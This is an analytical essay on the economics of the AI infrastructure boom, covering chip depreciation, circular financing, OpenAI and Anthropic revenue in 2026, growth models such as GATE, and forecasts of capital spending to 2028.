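Each year, the owner of a data centre has to earn enough from its customers to cover depreciation (the purchase price divided by the years the equipment lasts) and running costs. It also has to earn a return on the money tied up in the data centre, since investors could have put that money elsewhere.

$$\text{revenue needed per year} = \frac{\text{purchase price}}{\text{years of use}} + \text{running costs} + \text{return on capital}$$

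Suppose companies buy $700 billion of equipment in one year and want a 10% return on the part of the price they have not yet written off. The example uses Epoch AI's figures for running costs, which are $0.9 billion a year for a data centre that costs $38 billion.

| Per year, in billions | Equipment lasts five years | Equipment lasts three years |
|---|---|---|
| Write-off | $140 | $233 |
| Return on capital (average) | $42 | $47 |
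| Running costs | $17 | $17 |
| Revenue the owner needs | $199 | $297 |

The equipment's owner is often a cloud company that rents it to an AI developer, which also has to pay for staff, research and serving free users. Assuming Cahn's 50% margin, end customers would have to pay about $400 billion a year if the equipment lasts five years and about $590 billion if it lasts three.

These figures cover a single year's purchases. If companies kept buying $700 billion of equipment every year and it lasted five years, they would eventually have five years' worth in service and would need to earn about $1 trillion a year, before the developers' margin. If the equipment lasted three years, they would need about $0.9 trillion. The two totals are close because annual spending is the same, but with a three-year life the companies would have only three fifths as much equipment to earn the money with.

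The $700 billion figure is also too high for AI alone. Bain expects the five largest spenders to invest $780 billion in 2026, but ITPro notes that this includes projects unrelated to AI. The market research firm IDC puts AI infrastructure spending at $497 billion for the year, while Gartner's estimate, which covers a wider range of equipment, is more than $1 trillion. Based on IDC's figure, the owners would need about $140 billion a year over five years or $210 billion a year over three. Even these amounts are somewhat high, because part of the money goes into buildings and power lines, which last much longer than chips.

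### How long chips stay useful

Michael Burry, the investor who became famous for betting against the American housing market before 2008, thinks Nvidia chips and servers are economically useful for only two or three years, according to Asianet Newsable's *Michael Burry Says ‘You Could Have Heard It First’* (2026). Big technology companies write them off over five or six. Burry estimated that the longer schedule would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, and inflate Oracle's 2028 profits by 27% and Meta's by 21%.

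Starting in January 2025, Meta lengthened the assumed life of its servers to five and a half years, while Amazon cut its assumption from six years to five, according to Dr. Web's *Die KI-Bilanzlüge*. Amazon's change added $889 million to its expenses in the first nine months of 2025.

Burry also points to equipment that the companies have bought but not yet switched on. Asianet Newsable reported in *Michael Burry Warns Hyperscalers Are Hiding $3 Trillion In AI Liabilities* that five of them had more than $400 billion of assets under construction in September 2026. Accounting rules don't require companies to depreciate these assets until they enter service, so a chip in a warehouse loses value without reducing reported profit.

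Changing a chip's assumed life changes reported profits but not how much cash the company has paid. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) gives the example of a $40,000 chip, which costs $10,000 a year in the accounts over four years, or $5,000 a year over eight. If Burry is right, investors have been overestimating profits and may become less willing to fund the companies when they notice. But whether the spending pays off depends on how much the chip earns before it is no longer worth running. Rajgopal warns that even if an old chip still works, the accounts may be wrong and the purchase may have been a bad one.

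The companies and Burry could both be right, because hardware that lasts five years can still lose most of its value in three. If a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computation each year and rents fall to match, a chip earns 29% less each year than the year before. A chip that works for five years then earns 78% of its total rent in the first three.

But rents rose in early 2026, and Duprey's *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast* (2026) counts the prices customers pay for older chips as evidence against Burry. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued in November that better software keeps old hardware productive longer. Nvidia had already sent analysts a memo in November 2025 about how long its older chips last. According to Zonebourse's *Big Tech maquille-t-elle la facture de l'IA ?* (2026), Burry replied that the memo missed the point because he was criticising the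 accounts of Nvidia's customers, not Nvidia's own.

The rents are evidence against a two-year life, but they result from a shortage, and nobody has yet seen what a five-year-old AI chip earns when new ones are plentiful. Sequoia Capital's prediction of faster depreciation also depended on supply. In 2024, Cahn wrote that the chip shortage had largely ended and predicted that H100s would lose value faster over three or four years than buyers expected. The shortage had returned by 2026, but the prediction can't be fully judged until those three or four years end in 2027 or 2028.

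### Suppliers that fund their customers

In a circular deal, a company that sells chips or computing power invests in a customer, and the customer spends the money on the seller's products. The seller's revenue rises, which makes demand look stronger and may encourage further investment. Burry argues that these deals between chipmakers, cloud companies and AI developers prop up the whole boom.

Anthropic's prospectus shows how large these arrangements are. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in the company and promised up to $15 billion more, while Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon through 2036, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Google has invested about $23 billion and promised another $20 billion, and Anthropic will spend at least $114.5 billion with Google through 2033. Both companies resell Anthropic's Claude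 models and offer competing models. The chipmaker Broadcom guarantees debt that pays for chips that Anthropic rents.

But even if Amazon and Google invest everything they have promised, their $76 billion will cover only about a third of what Anthropic has agreed to spend with them. The rest must come from customers or other investors. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue from customers was $16.3 billion, already more than its compute bill of $8.95 billion.

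The criticism applies better to OpenAI, whose operating costs in the third quarter of 2026 were about twice its revenue. It therefore relies on investors for much of what it pays its suppliers. Those suppliers also depend heavily on OpenAI. An analyst estimated in CNA's *OpenAI's annualized recurring revenue nears $70 billion, source says* that OpenAI accounts for about half of the computing that customers have ordered from Oracle but not yet received. Circular deals therefore spread the damage if one developer fails, even where they haven't created false demand.

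### Railways and optical fibre

After Cahn's first estimate, defenders of the spending compared data centres to railways, where the track has to be laid before the trains and towns come. Cahn's answer, published by Sequoia Capital, is that the owner of the track between two cities has some power to set prices, because there is limited room for competing lines. By contrast, many companies sell computing power by the hour, and customers can easily switch between them. Chips also lose value faster than track, because better ones come out every year. Cahn adds that many railway investors lost their money, even though railways changed the economy.

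The telecom boom of the late 1990s resembles the AI boom more closely in its financing. Telecom companies borrowed to lay far more optical fibre than anyone needed at the time, and equipment makers such as Lucent lent them money to buy equipment. Many of the borrowers went bankrupt after 2000, but internet companies used the fibre cheaply for many years. AI chips left over from a crash would also be cheap, but they would be obsolete in a few years. The large difference so far is that the AI chips are being used. Much of the new fibre carried no traffic, while owners of AI chips were raising rental prices in early 2026.

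### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

In 2023, Cahn's question was hard to answer because there was so little revenue. OpenAI's run rate was $1.6 billion at the end of that year and reached $3.4 billion by the following June, according to the press report Sequoia Capital cites. *Frontier Model Competition Is Wide Open as Anthropic Closes the Gap* (Weber and Renbarger, 2025) gives run rates for OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2024. The mid-2025 figures in the table come from UNN's *OpenAI claims to reach $10 billion in annual revenue* (2025) and Mediafax's *Anthropic explodează* (2025), and the 2026 figures come mainly from Reuters and Bloomberg.

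| Run rate | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | $1.6 billion | no figure |
| June 2024 | $3.4 billion | no figure |
| End of 2024 | $5.5 billion | about $1 billion |
| Mid-2025 | $10 billion | $3 billion |
| End of 2025 | $20 billion | $9 billion (its own projection) |
| July–August 2026 | over $40 billion | $65 billion |
| End of September 2026 | about $50 billion | no figure |
| End of November 2026 | about $50 billion | no figure |

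Between Cahn's estimates of June 2024 and July 2026, the required revenue grew 2.5-fold, while the two companies' combined run rate grew more than 20-fold, to over $100 billion. The required revenue was at least 130 times their run rate in 2024 and about 14 times in 2026, or about three times if one spreads the $1.5 trillion over five years. Sceptics usually emphasise that the gap has grown in dollars, but it has shrunk relative to revenue. Cahn now says that AI coding tools offer a clearer way to earn the money back.

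Run rates are a loose measure, so the companies' quarterly results are a better test. In *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*, Jin reports the third-quarter figures that OpenAI gave investors on 10 November 2026.

| 2026, in billions | OpenAI, second quarter | OpenAI, third quarter | Anthropic, second quarter | Anthropic, third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $6.7 | $10.0 | $11.6 | $17.0 |
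| Operating profit or loss | –$10.1 | –$10.9 | about +$1 | –$0.6 |

OpenAI's losses grew more slowly than its revenue. Its adjusted operating margin, which leaves out some costs, improved from –150% to –109%. Anthropic's was 15%, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, but $72.4 billion of that was a non-cash accounting charge, mainly due to the rise in the company's value.

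The two companies' revenues aren't quite comparable. When a customer buys Claude through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the whole sale as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. But this can't explain the gap between them. Anthropic paid at most about a sixth of its revenue in the first half of the year in fees to cloud companies and other partners. Even with a sixth taken off, its third-quarter revenue would still have been about $14 billion.

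Together they earned $27 billion in the third quarter, or $108 billion at a yearly rate. The example above required about $400 billion a year from end customers to repay one year's purchases, or roughly $280 billion on IDC's narrower count. So the sceptics are right that revenue in 2026 did not cover the spending. But the comparison is a little unfair, because it leaves out what Google, Microsoft and others earn from their own AI products, and what Google and Meta gain by using the chips to sell advertising. Also, most of the equipment bought in 2026 will have been in service only a short time by the end of the year, so its cost should be compared with revenue from 2027 onwards.

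Whether revenue will repay the spending therefore depends much more on growth than on current revenue. The companies' combined revenue rose 47% from the second quarter to the third. Another year at that pace would bring it to about $500 billion, which would refute the argument, at least for the equipment bought in 2026. If revenue didn't grow for a year, it would be far too low to repay the spending. Anthropic warned investors that its growth would probably slow, possibly sharply, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that buying computing capacity for 10x yearly growth and getting 5x could bankrupt the company.

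### OpenAI's missing $20 billion, and the stall in autumn 2026

OpenAI's growth has been especially hard to judge because news outlets reported very different run rates for September 2026. On 29 September, a source told Reuters that the run rate was approaching $70 billion, more than 70% higher than at the start of July. Nine days later, the Financial Times, citing documents for OpenAI's backers, reported that the September run rate was close to $50 billion.

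Sources differ on why CNBC had reported $68 billion when OpenAI's annualised revenue was near $50 billion. Reuters' *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026) attributes the difference mainly to an attempt to count revenue the way Anthropic does, including sales through cloud partners. Similarly, a person familiar with the matter told CNBC that the higher number included partners' gross revenue, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026). Business Today reports instead that investors took a run rate of $40 billion for August and added 70% growth, which OpenAI had measured from an earlier and lower starting point, to get $68 billion.

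OpenAI's quarterly revenue supports the lower figure. If its run rate rose steadily by 70% over the quarter, from about $29 billion to $50 billion, the company would have taken in about $9.9 billion, close to the $10 billion it reported. A 70% rise to $70 billion would have brought in about $14 billion. So $50 billion is the correct figure under OpenAI's own accounting, and the $70 billion was either a gross figure or a mistake. Either way, OpenAI did not lose $20 billion of business in October.

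OpenAI's revenue apparently did stop growing. On 3 December the Wall Street Journal reported, in an article also carried by Hindustan Times (2026), that the company's run rate was still about $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below its internal outlook for the quarter. That implies an outlook of about $62 billion. The Journal's anonymous sources mostly blamed a disappointing new model, GPT-6.2. Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff* that OpenAI replied that its enterprise run rate had doubled in the third quarter and its advertising business was growing quickly. Neither statement contradicts the Journal's report, because the doubling happened before October and advertising brings in only about $3 billion a year.

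Two flat months are not much evidence, especially right after a quarter of nearly 50% growth. The stall could also be hard to see in the next results, because a run rate that stays at $50 billion for the whole fourth quarter would still produce revenue of about $12.5 billion, 25% more than in the third. But OpenAI has signed contracts for around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade, and it can't pay for that with revenue of $50 billion a year.

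One AI company's revenue may stall because its customers have moved to another. The Journal's article included a chart with data from OpenRouter, a service through which businesses use models from many developers. According to Freedom Bunker's very sceptical blog post *From Bad To Worse* (2026), the chart showed OpenAI's share of business spending, compared with Anthropic's, rising from about 20% in January to nearly 60% after GPT-6 came out in September, then falling back to the mid-30s. If customers can switch that quickly, OpenAI's revenue is a poor guide to total demand for AI.

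OpenAI missed its revenue target for the first quarter, and The Decoder's *OpenAI misses revenue targets as Anthropic and Google close in* (2026) attributed much of the shortfall to its rivals. Anthropic's quarterly revenue then rose from $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion, so customers were still spending on AI.

No figures yet show whether Anthropic gained the spending that OpenAI missed in October and November, and the reported figures for Anthropic's earlier growth are not very encouraging. Its revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, after growing more than 140% in the second, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Third-quarter revenue was $68 billion at a yearly rate, barely above the $65 billion run rate that Anthropic had already reached in July. Reuters' sources had expected $100 billion by the end of the year, but investors later cut their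 forecasts to about $74 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026). Some of the spending that OpenAI missed may have gone to Google or to cheaper Chinese models instead. Lost share would be a good explanation for OpenAI's stall, but it would help the companies building data centres only if total spending on AI kept rising.

### Cloud revenue and business buyers

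Cloud companies' sales are the other obvious source of revenue. They grew more than 25% over the year in the results available to J.P. Morgan Asset Management in January 2026, and Asianet Newsable described their growth as still strong in September. Part of that growth comes from AI developers. Anthropic's compute bill of almost $40 billion a year and OpenAI's $50 billion budget total roughly $90 billion, much of which goes to the large cloud companies.

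Adding cloud revenue to AI developers' revenue would count some money twice, because developers pay part of what they earn to cloud companies. According to PYMNTS, Anthropic earned $1.70 in the third quarter for each dollar it spent on compute, so about 59 cents of each dollar it earned went to the owners of data centres. The problem is worse with OpenAI, because some of what it pays cloud companies comes from investors rather than customers. Rising cloud sales are good evidence that the equipment is in use, but weaker evidence that anyone outside the industry is paying enough to cover its cost.

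Surveys suggest that businesses are more enthusiastic about AI than committed to it. J.P. Morgan Asset Management reports that roughly 60% of firms expected to expand their AI budgets significantly, when only 17% of American firms said they used AI. It isn't clear how much of this would be new spending and how much would replace spending on other software. Large firms spend about $1,000 to $3,500 per employee on software each year. At the top of that range, JPMorgan's $650 billion equals the entire software budget for 186 million employees, so it matters a great deal whether firms will pay for AI with money they now spend on labour.

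Companies' actual spending is more informative than their planned spending. Nearly 12,000 organisations were paying Anthropic at least $100,000 a year by mid-2026, up from fewer than 1,000 a year earlier, and about 250 paid $10 million or more. More than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, were paying at least $100,000, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026). At least some of these customers are doing more than testing a chatbot with spare money. But five of them supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue, so decisions by a few customers could change its growth considerably.

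### Fast growth and falling prices

The main reply to the sceptics is that they underestimated how fast revenue could grow. Anthropic's revenue run rate went from $1 billion to $3 billion in five months of 2025. An investor at the venture capital firm Meritech said he had looked at more than 200 software companies that had gone public and never seen such growth, according to Mediafax. The data company Snowflake had needed six quarters to go from $1 billion to $2 billion. Anthropic's run rate has since grown another 20-fold. A 2024 forecast that used the fastest-growing software companies as its upper limit would have been far too low.

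Epoch AI found that demand for tokens was outgrowing the capacity to serve them. Such a shortage would explain the higher rents and is hard to reconcile with the idea that companies have built data centres nobody needs.

Revenue does not necessarily grow as fast as demand for tokens, however. The two developers' combined revenue was growing at a yearly rate of about 4.7x in the third quarter. If demand for tokens was still growing about 10x a year, as Epoch roughly estimated, they were earning only about half as much per token as a year earlier. That drop is not a problem for them if the cost of serving a token falls just as fast. But both companies cut the prices of some models in 2026, and OpenAI did it to win customers from Anthropic, which sellers don't usually need to do in a shortage.

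The effect on profits differs between OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service, fell from 40% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, when it had to buy expensive capacity at short notice, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* (2026). OpenAI also has to serve many people who pay nothing, as only about 8.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users were paying customers in the third quarter of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Anthropic spent only about 15% of its revenue on computing for paying customers in the first half of the year, which leaves it far more room to cut prices in a price war.

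## The case that investment will keep growing

People who expect investment to keep growing point out that AI spending and revenue have been growing at similar rates. As long as that lasts, developers can show investors the revenue from one round of investment when they ask for the next. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (September 2025) gives the most thorough version of this argument and treats continued growth as the default forecast. Epoch takes the recent growth rate, looks at what caused it, and assumes it will continue unless there is an obvious reason it can't. Epoch notes that in 2020 this method would have predicted the size of the largest training run of 2024 fairly accurately.

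### Extending the trends to 2030

The cost of training a frontier model has grown about 2.5x a year, and Epoch AI expects it to keep growing 2x to 3x a year. If it does, the largest training run in 2030 would use about 1e29 FLOP on a cluster costing about $200 billion, nearly 1% of annual US GDP at the time of Epoch's estimate. Developing a single model would cost only billions of dollars, because the developer keeps using the cluster after the run ends.

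Nesov's figure for 2030 was $770 billion or more, but the two forecasts give nearly the same cost for a run of a given size. On Nesov's original trend, a system able to do 1e29 FLOP in one run costs about $220 billion and arrives about half a year after the 2028 system. Nesov's revised figures, like Epoch's forecast, put a run of that size in about 2030, on a system that would cost roughly $275 billion at Epoch's price per gigawatt. The dispute is mainly over who would pay for such a run.

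Epoch argues that customers would fund the investment. It found that the largest developers' revenue had been growing 2x to 3x a year, and it projects hundreds of billions of dollars a year by 2030. OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined run rate of $13 billion in mid-2025. That would reach about $420 billion by mid-2030 if it doubled every year, and $3.2 trillion if it tripled. In the first year it actually grew about eightfold, to $105 billion. If it had tripled each year, it would not have reached that level until the first half of 2027.

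Epoch also found that Nvidia's share price made sense only if the company's revenue grew to about $200 billion a year, and that hardware makers' valuations implied AI would eventually generate more than $1 trillion a year. This is weak evidence that investment will keep growing, since share prices would look the same in a bubble.

Epoch thinks the most credible ways the forecast could fail are a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, a shortage of chips or energy, and the automation of AI research. It adds that a recession or a war could also break the trend. Automated research might raise the return on computing power and attract more money, or it might let developers reach the same capability with less.

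Epoch describes how investors might lose confidence. Capabilities stop improving much, so investors no longer expect to earn back the cost of larger training runs, and companies make their money by serving models about as good as the ones they already have. Training compute could then stall while companies kept building data centres for inference, and the stall might not show up in annual capital expenditure.

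### The value of the world's labour

Extrapolation can't explain why customers would pay so much more than they do now. The usual explanation is that AI competes for the money that now pays people to work. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, put the total pay of the world's workers at about $50 trillion a year, which is about half of world output. How much of this AI companies could earn depends on two unknown shares:

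$$\text{AI revenue} = \text{world pay} \times \text{share of work done by AI} \times \text{share of that pay charged by sellers}$$

The shares in the table are assumptions, chosen to show how the result changes.

| Share of paid work done by AI | Sellers charge 10% of the former pay | Sellers charge 25% | Sellers charge 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $50 billion | $125 billion | $250 billion |
| 5% | $250 billion | $625 billion | $1.25 trillion |
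| 20% | $1 trillion | $2.5 trillion | $5 trillion |

In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualized revenue of $108 billion, about 0.2% of world pay. If AI did 5% of the world's paid work at a quarter of the old price, revenue would be close to the $650 billion that JPMorgan thought necessary. Paying for $700 billion of equipment every year would take about $2 trillion from end customers if developers keep a 50% margin. To bring in that much at a quarter of the old price, AI would have to do about 16% of all paid work. To reach Bain's $6 trillion, it would have to do 24%, even at half the old price.

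The argument's main strength is that these shares, though large, are far below full automation. AI could repay very large investments even if it fell well short of its promoters' hopes.

The share that sellers can charge is the weakest part of the calculation. A customer won't switch from a person to an AI system without saving money, and competition between developers pushes the price down towards the cost of running the chips, which would leave users with most of the benefit. OpenAI and Anthropic were both cutting prices in 2026. The $50 trillion would also shrink as AI took over tasks, because a task that AI does for a tenth of the price no longer earns anyone the old wage. But people buy more of something when it gets cheaper, and some will pay for AI to do work they would never have hired a person to do.

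A good part of world pay also goes to people who build, clean, cook or nurse, and AI can't take over that work without robots. And the wage total doesn't show when AI revenue would arrive. A chip that enters service in 2026 has to earn back its price by about 2031, so a developer that is right about the size of the market could still go bankrupt if the revenue comes too late.

Potlogea and Ho go further, arguing that if AI will eventually do most work, huge spending in advance could be worthwhile because it brings that day closer. If AI companies would then earn $5 trillion a year, a tenth of what workers worldwide earn today, getting there a year sooner would be worth about $5 trillion to them, ignoring costs. Even a 10% chance of doing so would justify $500 billion of extra spending. This reasoning could keep investors funding AI through several years of losses, but only if they think the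 chance is real and expect the companies they back to be among those that earn the money.

### GATE and the $25 trillion result

GATE, an economic model that Epoch AI released in March 2025, works out this logic for the whole world economy. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), describes three linked parts:

- Spending on chips and research produces computing power, which the model adjusts upwards as algorithms improve.
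- The size of the largest training run helps determine what share of the world's tasks AI can do. The computing power used for inference determines how many "digital workers" are available to do them.
- The digital workers raise output, and part of the extra output pays for more computing power.

An imaginary planner decides how much the world consumes and invests to give people as much consumption as possible over time, counting future consumption somewhat less than present consumption. In the standard version of the model, the planner knows in advance how much computing power full automation will take.

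With GATE's default settings, the planner invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24% of world output. That is more than 50 times the total capital spending of the nine largest cloud companies that year. According to Potlogea and Ho, growth in GATE can exceed 20% a year once AI has automated only 30% of tasks, so the planner is willing to give up a quarter of one year's output to get there sooner.

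Epoch AI doesn't take the number literally. Its announcement of the model, *GATE* (2025), gave a slightly lower default of nearly $20 trillion a year, called it unrealistic, and advised against reading the results as precise predictions. Potlogea and Ho consider another default result, world economic growth of 23% in 2027, extremely unlikely.

An obvious objection is that real investors are uncertain. GATE has an optional setting for this, in which the planner considers several possible relationships between computing power and automation. If $p_i$ is the probability that relationship $f_i$ is the true one, and $U(x, f_i)$ is the benefit to households from investment plan $x$ in that case, the planner solves

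$$\max_x \sum_i p_i \, U(x, f_i)$$

Potlogea and Ho gave equal probability to AI eventually being able to do everything and to it never getting past 30% of tasks. The two cases look the same at first, so the planner has to buy more computing power to find out which is true. Potlogea and Ho also assumed that developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, which made little difference on its own. With both changes, first-year investment fell from 24% of world output to about 15%, which is still at least 15 times what the world was spending on AI in May 2026.

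So uncertainty of this kind closes only part of the gap. But the test was a weak one, because even in its bad outcome AI could do 30% of all tasks, which would probably make the industry enormously profitable. The planner never has to consider that AI might get stuck at 3%, which is closer to what sceptical investors worry about. A 50% chance of full automation is also probably much higher than most lenders would accept.

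The other objection concerns delays. Edelman and Ho note in their essay on lead times for Epoch AI that GATE doesn't explicitly include steps that must happen one after another. Building quickly costs more in the model, but a planner willing to pay can still do it. In reality, nobody could have spent $25 trillion on AI in 2025, because the factories to make that many chips didn't exist and would have taken years to build.

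For the question of funding, the planner is a bigger problem than either omission, because it counts benefits to everyone, while a lender counts only repayments. The technical paper lists this among GATE's limitations, noting that the model has no competing companies and produces no prices, wages or interest rates. Its results can suggest that more AI investment would be good for the world, but not that Amazon's shareholders would get their money back.

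Potlogea and Ho admit they don't know why actual investment is so much lower. Possible reasons they mention include future regulation and taxes, the unknown cost of automating physical work, and conformism among investors. They also allow that the model may be wrong in ways investors can see. They still regard the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but given the size of the gap, it seems at least as likely to be evidence against the model.

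### A trillion-dollar cluster

In *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that "many trillions of dollars" would go into chips, data centres and power before the end of the decade, and that American electricity production would grow by tens of percent. The essay forecast that yearly investment in AI infrastructure would reach $8 trillion, according to Stock Alarm's *Situational Awareness, Two Years Later* (2026). Until then, investment would roughly double every year and AI revenue would double every six months.

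The forecast has held up well so far. If investment doubles every year and reaches $8 trillion in 2030, it has to be $500 billion in 2026. IDC's narrow count of AI infrastructure spending for that year is $497 billion, and broader counts are about twice as high. Doubling every six months means growing fourfold in a year, and the combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic grew about 4.5x in 2025. This was not an easy prediction to make in June 2024, when Cahn was asking where $600 billion of revenue would come from.

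The trillion-dollar cluster is still far away. The largest sites of 2026 cost around $35 billion, and that cost would have to grow about 2.3x a year to reach $1 trillion in 2030, which is the growth rate Nesov measured. But the forecast's success up to 2026 is weak evidence about the remaining years, because a few rich companies could pay for the first doublings out of their existing businesses. AI investment of $8 trillion would take about 6% of world output, which almost certainly requires the kind of AI that Aschenbrenner expected by 2027.

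### Tying revenue to capability

Most revenue forecasts extend a line through time. In its 2026 update on AI timelines, AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, linked revenue to how capable the models are. It measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and found that the leading developer's revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index:

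$$\text{revenue growth per year} = 10^{\,\text{index points gained per year} \,/\, 15}$$

The group uses the relationship to estimate when AI will be able to replace human programmers, but it is also a reason to expect investment to keep growing. More computing power produces better models, which bring in the revenue to buy more computing power. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, which would mean revenue growth of about 8.6x a year. Models without reasoning training improved by only 6 points a year, but even at that pace revenue would grow 2.5x a year, about as fast as the cost of training.

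AI Futures Project doubts that the relationship will hold that far. It expects growth to slow soon, and its central estimate is 5x to 7x a year. If Anthropic's revenue grew at that rate from its third-quarter level, Anthropic alone would take in between $340 billion and $480 billion a year by the third quarter of 2027. That is roughly what end customers would have to pay to repay one year's equipment purchases. But Anthropic's growth in the third quarter was already slightly below that range, at about 4.6x a year, and investors' forecasts for the end of 2026 implied much slower growth.

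The formula's fit also doesn't show that a higher index causes higher revenue. Anthropic's revenue grew about 10x a year for several years while the index rose about 15 points a year, and any two quantities that rise steadily will fit a formula like this. A better test is whether revenue growth changes when the index speeds up or slows down, but there are very few such cases yet. AI Futures Project itself points out that revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a developer gives to customers instead of research. It also depends on which rival model customers choose, as OpenAI found in the autumn of 2026. The formula makes it plausible that better models will keep bringing in more money, but we can't use it to predict how much.

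### Analysts' projections for 2027 and 2028

TrendForce, a chip and server market research firm, publishes the most widely quoted projection of capital expenditure and has repeatedly raised its figure for 2026. ITWeb's *Top cloud service providers reach combined $710bn capex* (2026) reported in February that TrendForce expected eight companies to spend more than $710 billion. TrendForce's *North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx* (2026) gave $830 billion in May for nine companies, with part of the increase coming from the addition of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. By August the figure was $887 billion, according to Evertiq's *AI server shipments forecast raised to 31% YoY in 2026* (2026). In October it was $957 billion.

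The October forecast also put 2027 spending above $1.5 trillion, up from $1.3 trillion in August. Asianet Newsable reported that the investment bank UBS raised its forecast after the third-quarter results and added a figure for 2028. UBS tries to count spending on AI, while TrendForce counts everything its nine companies build or buy, so the totals aren't strictly comparable.

| Forecast | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
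|---|---|---|---|
| TrendForce, October 2026 | $957 billion | over $1.5 trillion | no figure |
| UBS, late 2026 | $1 trillion | $1.4 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| Doubling every year to $8 trillion in 2030 (Aschenbrenner) | $0.5 trillion | $1 trillion | $2 trillion |

Computing power will grow less in 2027 than TrendForce's spending forecast suggests. EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers' 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) attributes the higher forecast to more expensive servers, scarce and expensive components, and some suppliers' demands for payment in advance. Paying in 2027 for parts that arrive in 2028 adds no computing power in 2027, and it reduces the spending recorded in 2028.

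TrendForce expects revenue from AI servers to grow 92% in 2027, to nearly $920 billion, but shipments to grow only 36%. The average server would therefore cost about 41% more. Some of that increase would pay for better machines. If computation per server rises 1.4x, the usual yearly improvement for chips, new computing capacity would grow about 1.9x, compared with 2.5x in recent years. Spending would grow at almost the same rate, so buyers would get no more computation per dollar than in 2026, whereas they would normally expect at least a third more. This estimate of capacity growth is rough, and it would be too low if the new server racks also hold more chips.

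Memory is the main cause of the higher prices. In August, TrendForce estimated that memory would account for 47% of the large cloud companies' capital expenditure in 2026 and 68% in 2027, according to Evertiq's *Memory to account for 68% of cloud giant CapEx by 2027* (2026). The 2027 figure is hard to believe. TrendForce then expected capital expenditure of $1.3 trillion that year, so memory would take almost $900 billion, but its October forecast for all servers sold in 2027 was only about $1.1 trillion. That would leave far too little for processors, unless the companies are paying for a lot of memory well before they use it.

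UBS advised its clients to keep investing in AI, but it forecast that growth in spending would nearly stop about when the sceptics expect. Spending rises 40% in 2027 and then only about 7% in 2028. With hardware improving 1.4x a year, 7% more money would buy about 1.5x as much new computing power as the year before. That is close to what Nesov predicted for the years after 2028, assuming funding had run out. Under the assumptions used earlier for flat spending, the total stock of computing power would still grow about 80% in 2028, because purchases would be large relative to what companies already had.

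UBS's forecast of 7% growth in 2028 is weak evidence of what companies will spend. They have said little about their plans for that year, so a forecaster has few to add up and may just be cautious. TrendForce began 2026 expecting 61% growth that year and had raised its forecast to 106% by October. That revision of 45 percentage points is much larger than the growth UBS expects in 2028.

UBS expects no collapse, partly because cloud revenue was accelerating in the third quarter, with Google Cloud up 103% over the year and Microsoft's Azure up 48%. Neoclouds, whose debt had fallen in price, also account for only about 8% of the spending in its forecast, while Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX account for 80%. UBS therefore expects some delayed projects and some mergers among the weaker companies. It would change its mind if AI developers' revenue growth slowed meaningfully, if cloud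 companies had more idle capacity, or if cheaper AI didn't increase use enough. OpenAI's revenue growth may already have slowed.

Companies have already placed many of the orders behind the projections for 2027. Dell sold $16.4 billion of AI servers in the quarter that ended in July 2026 and had another $95 billion on order, nearly six quarters' worth at that rate. Buyers can delay or cancel orders, though, and in a shortage they tend to order early and ask for more than they need. TrendForce and UBS also add up the plans of largely the same companies, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Forecasts built this way rose with the companies' budgets through 2026 and would fall just as quickly if those budgets shrank.

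## Whether electricity, chips or construction will stop growth before money does

The forecasts for 2027 and 2028 add up what companies intend to spend. To turn that money into computing power, suppliers have to make the chips and memory, put up the buildings and deliver the electricity. A shortage of any of these could slow growth while investors were still willing to pay. Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* set aside the question of who would pay and estimated that the largest training run physically possible by 2030 would use about 2e29 FLOP. That is 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4 and almost exactly what growth of 4x a year would produce.

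### The four limits in Epoch's 2024 study

| Limit | Supply available to one run in 2030 | Largest possible run, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 1–5 gigawatts | 1e28 to 3e29 |
| Power over several sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2e28 to 2e30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 1e29 to 5e30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6e28 to 2e32 |
| Latency | up to nine months of training | 3e30 to 1e32 |

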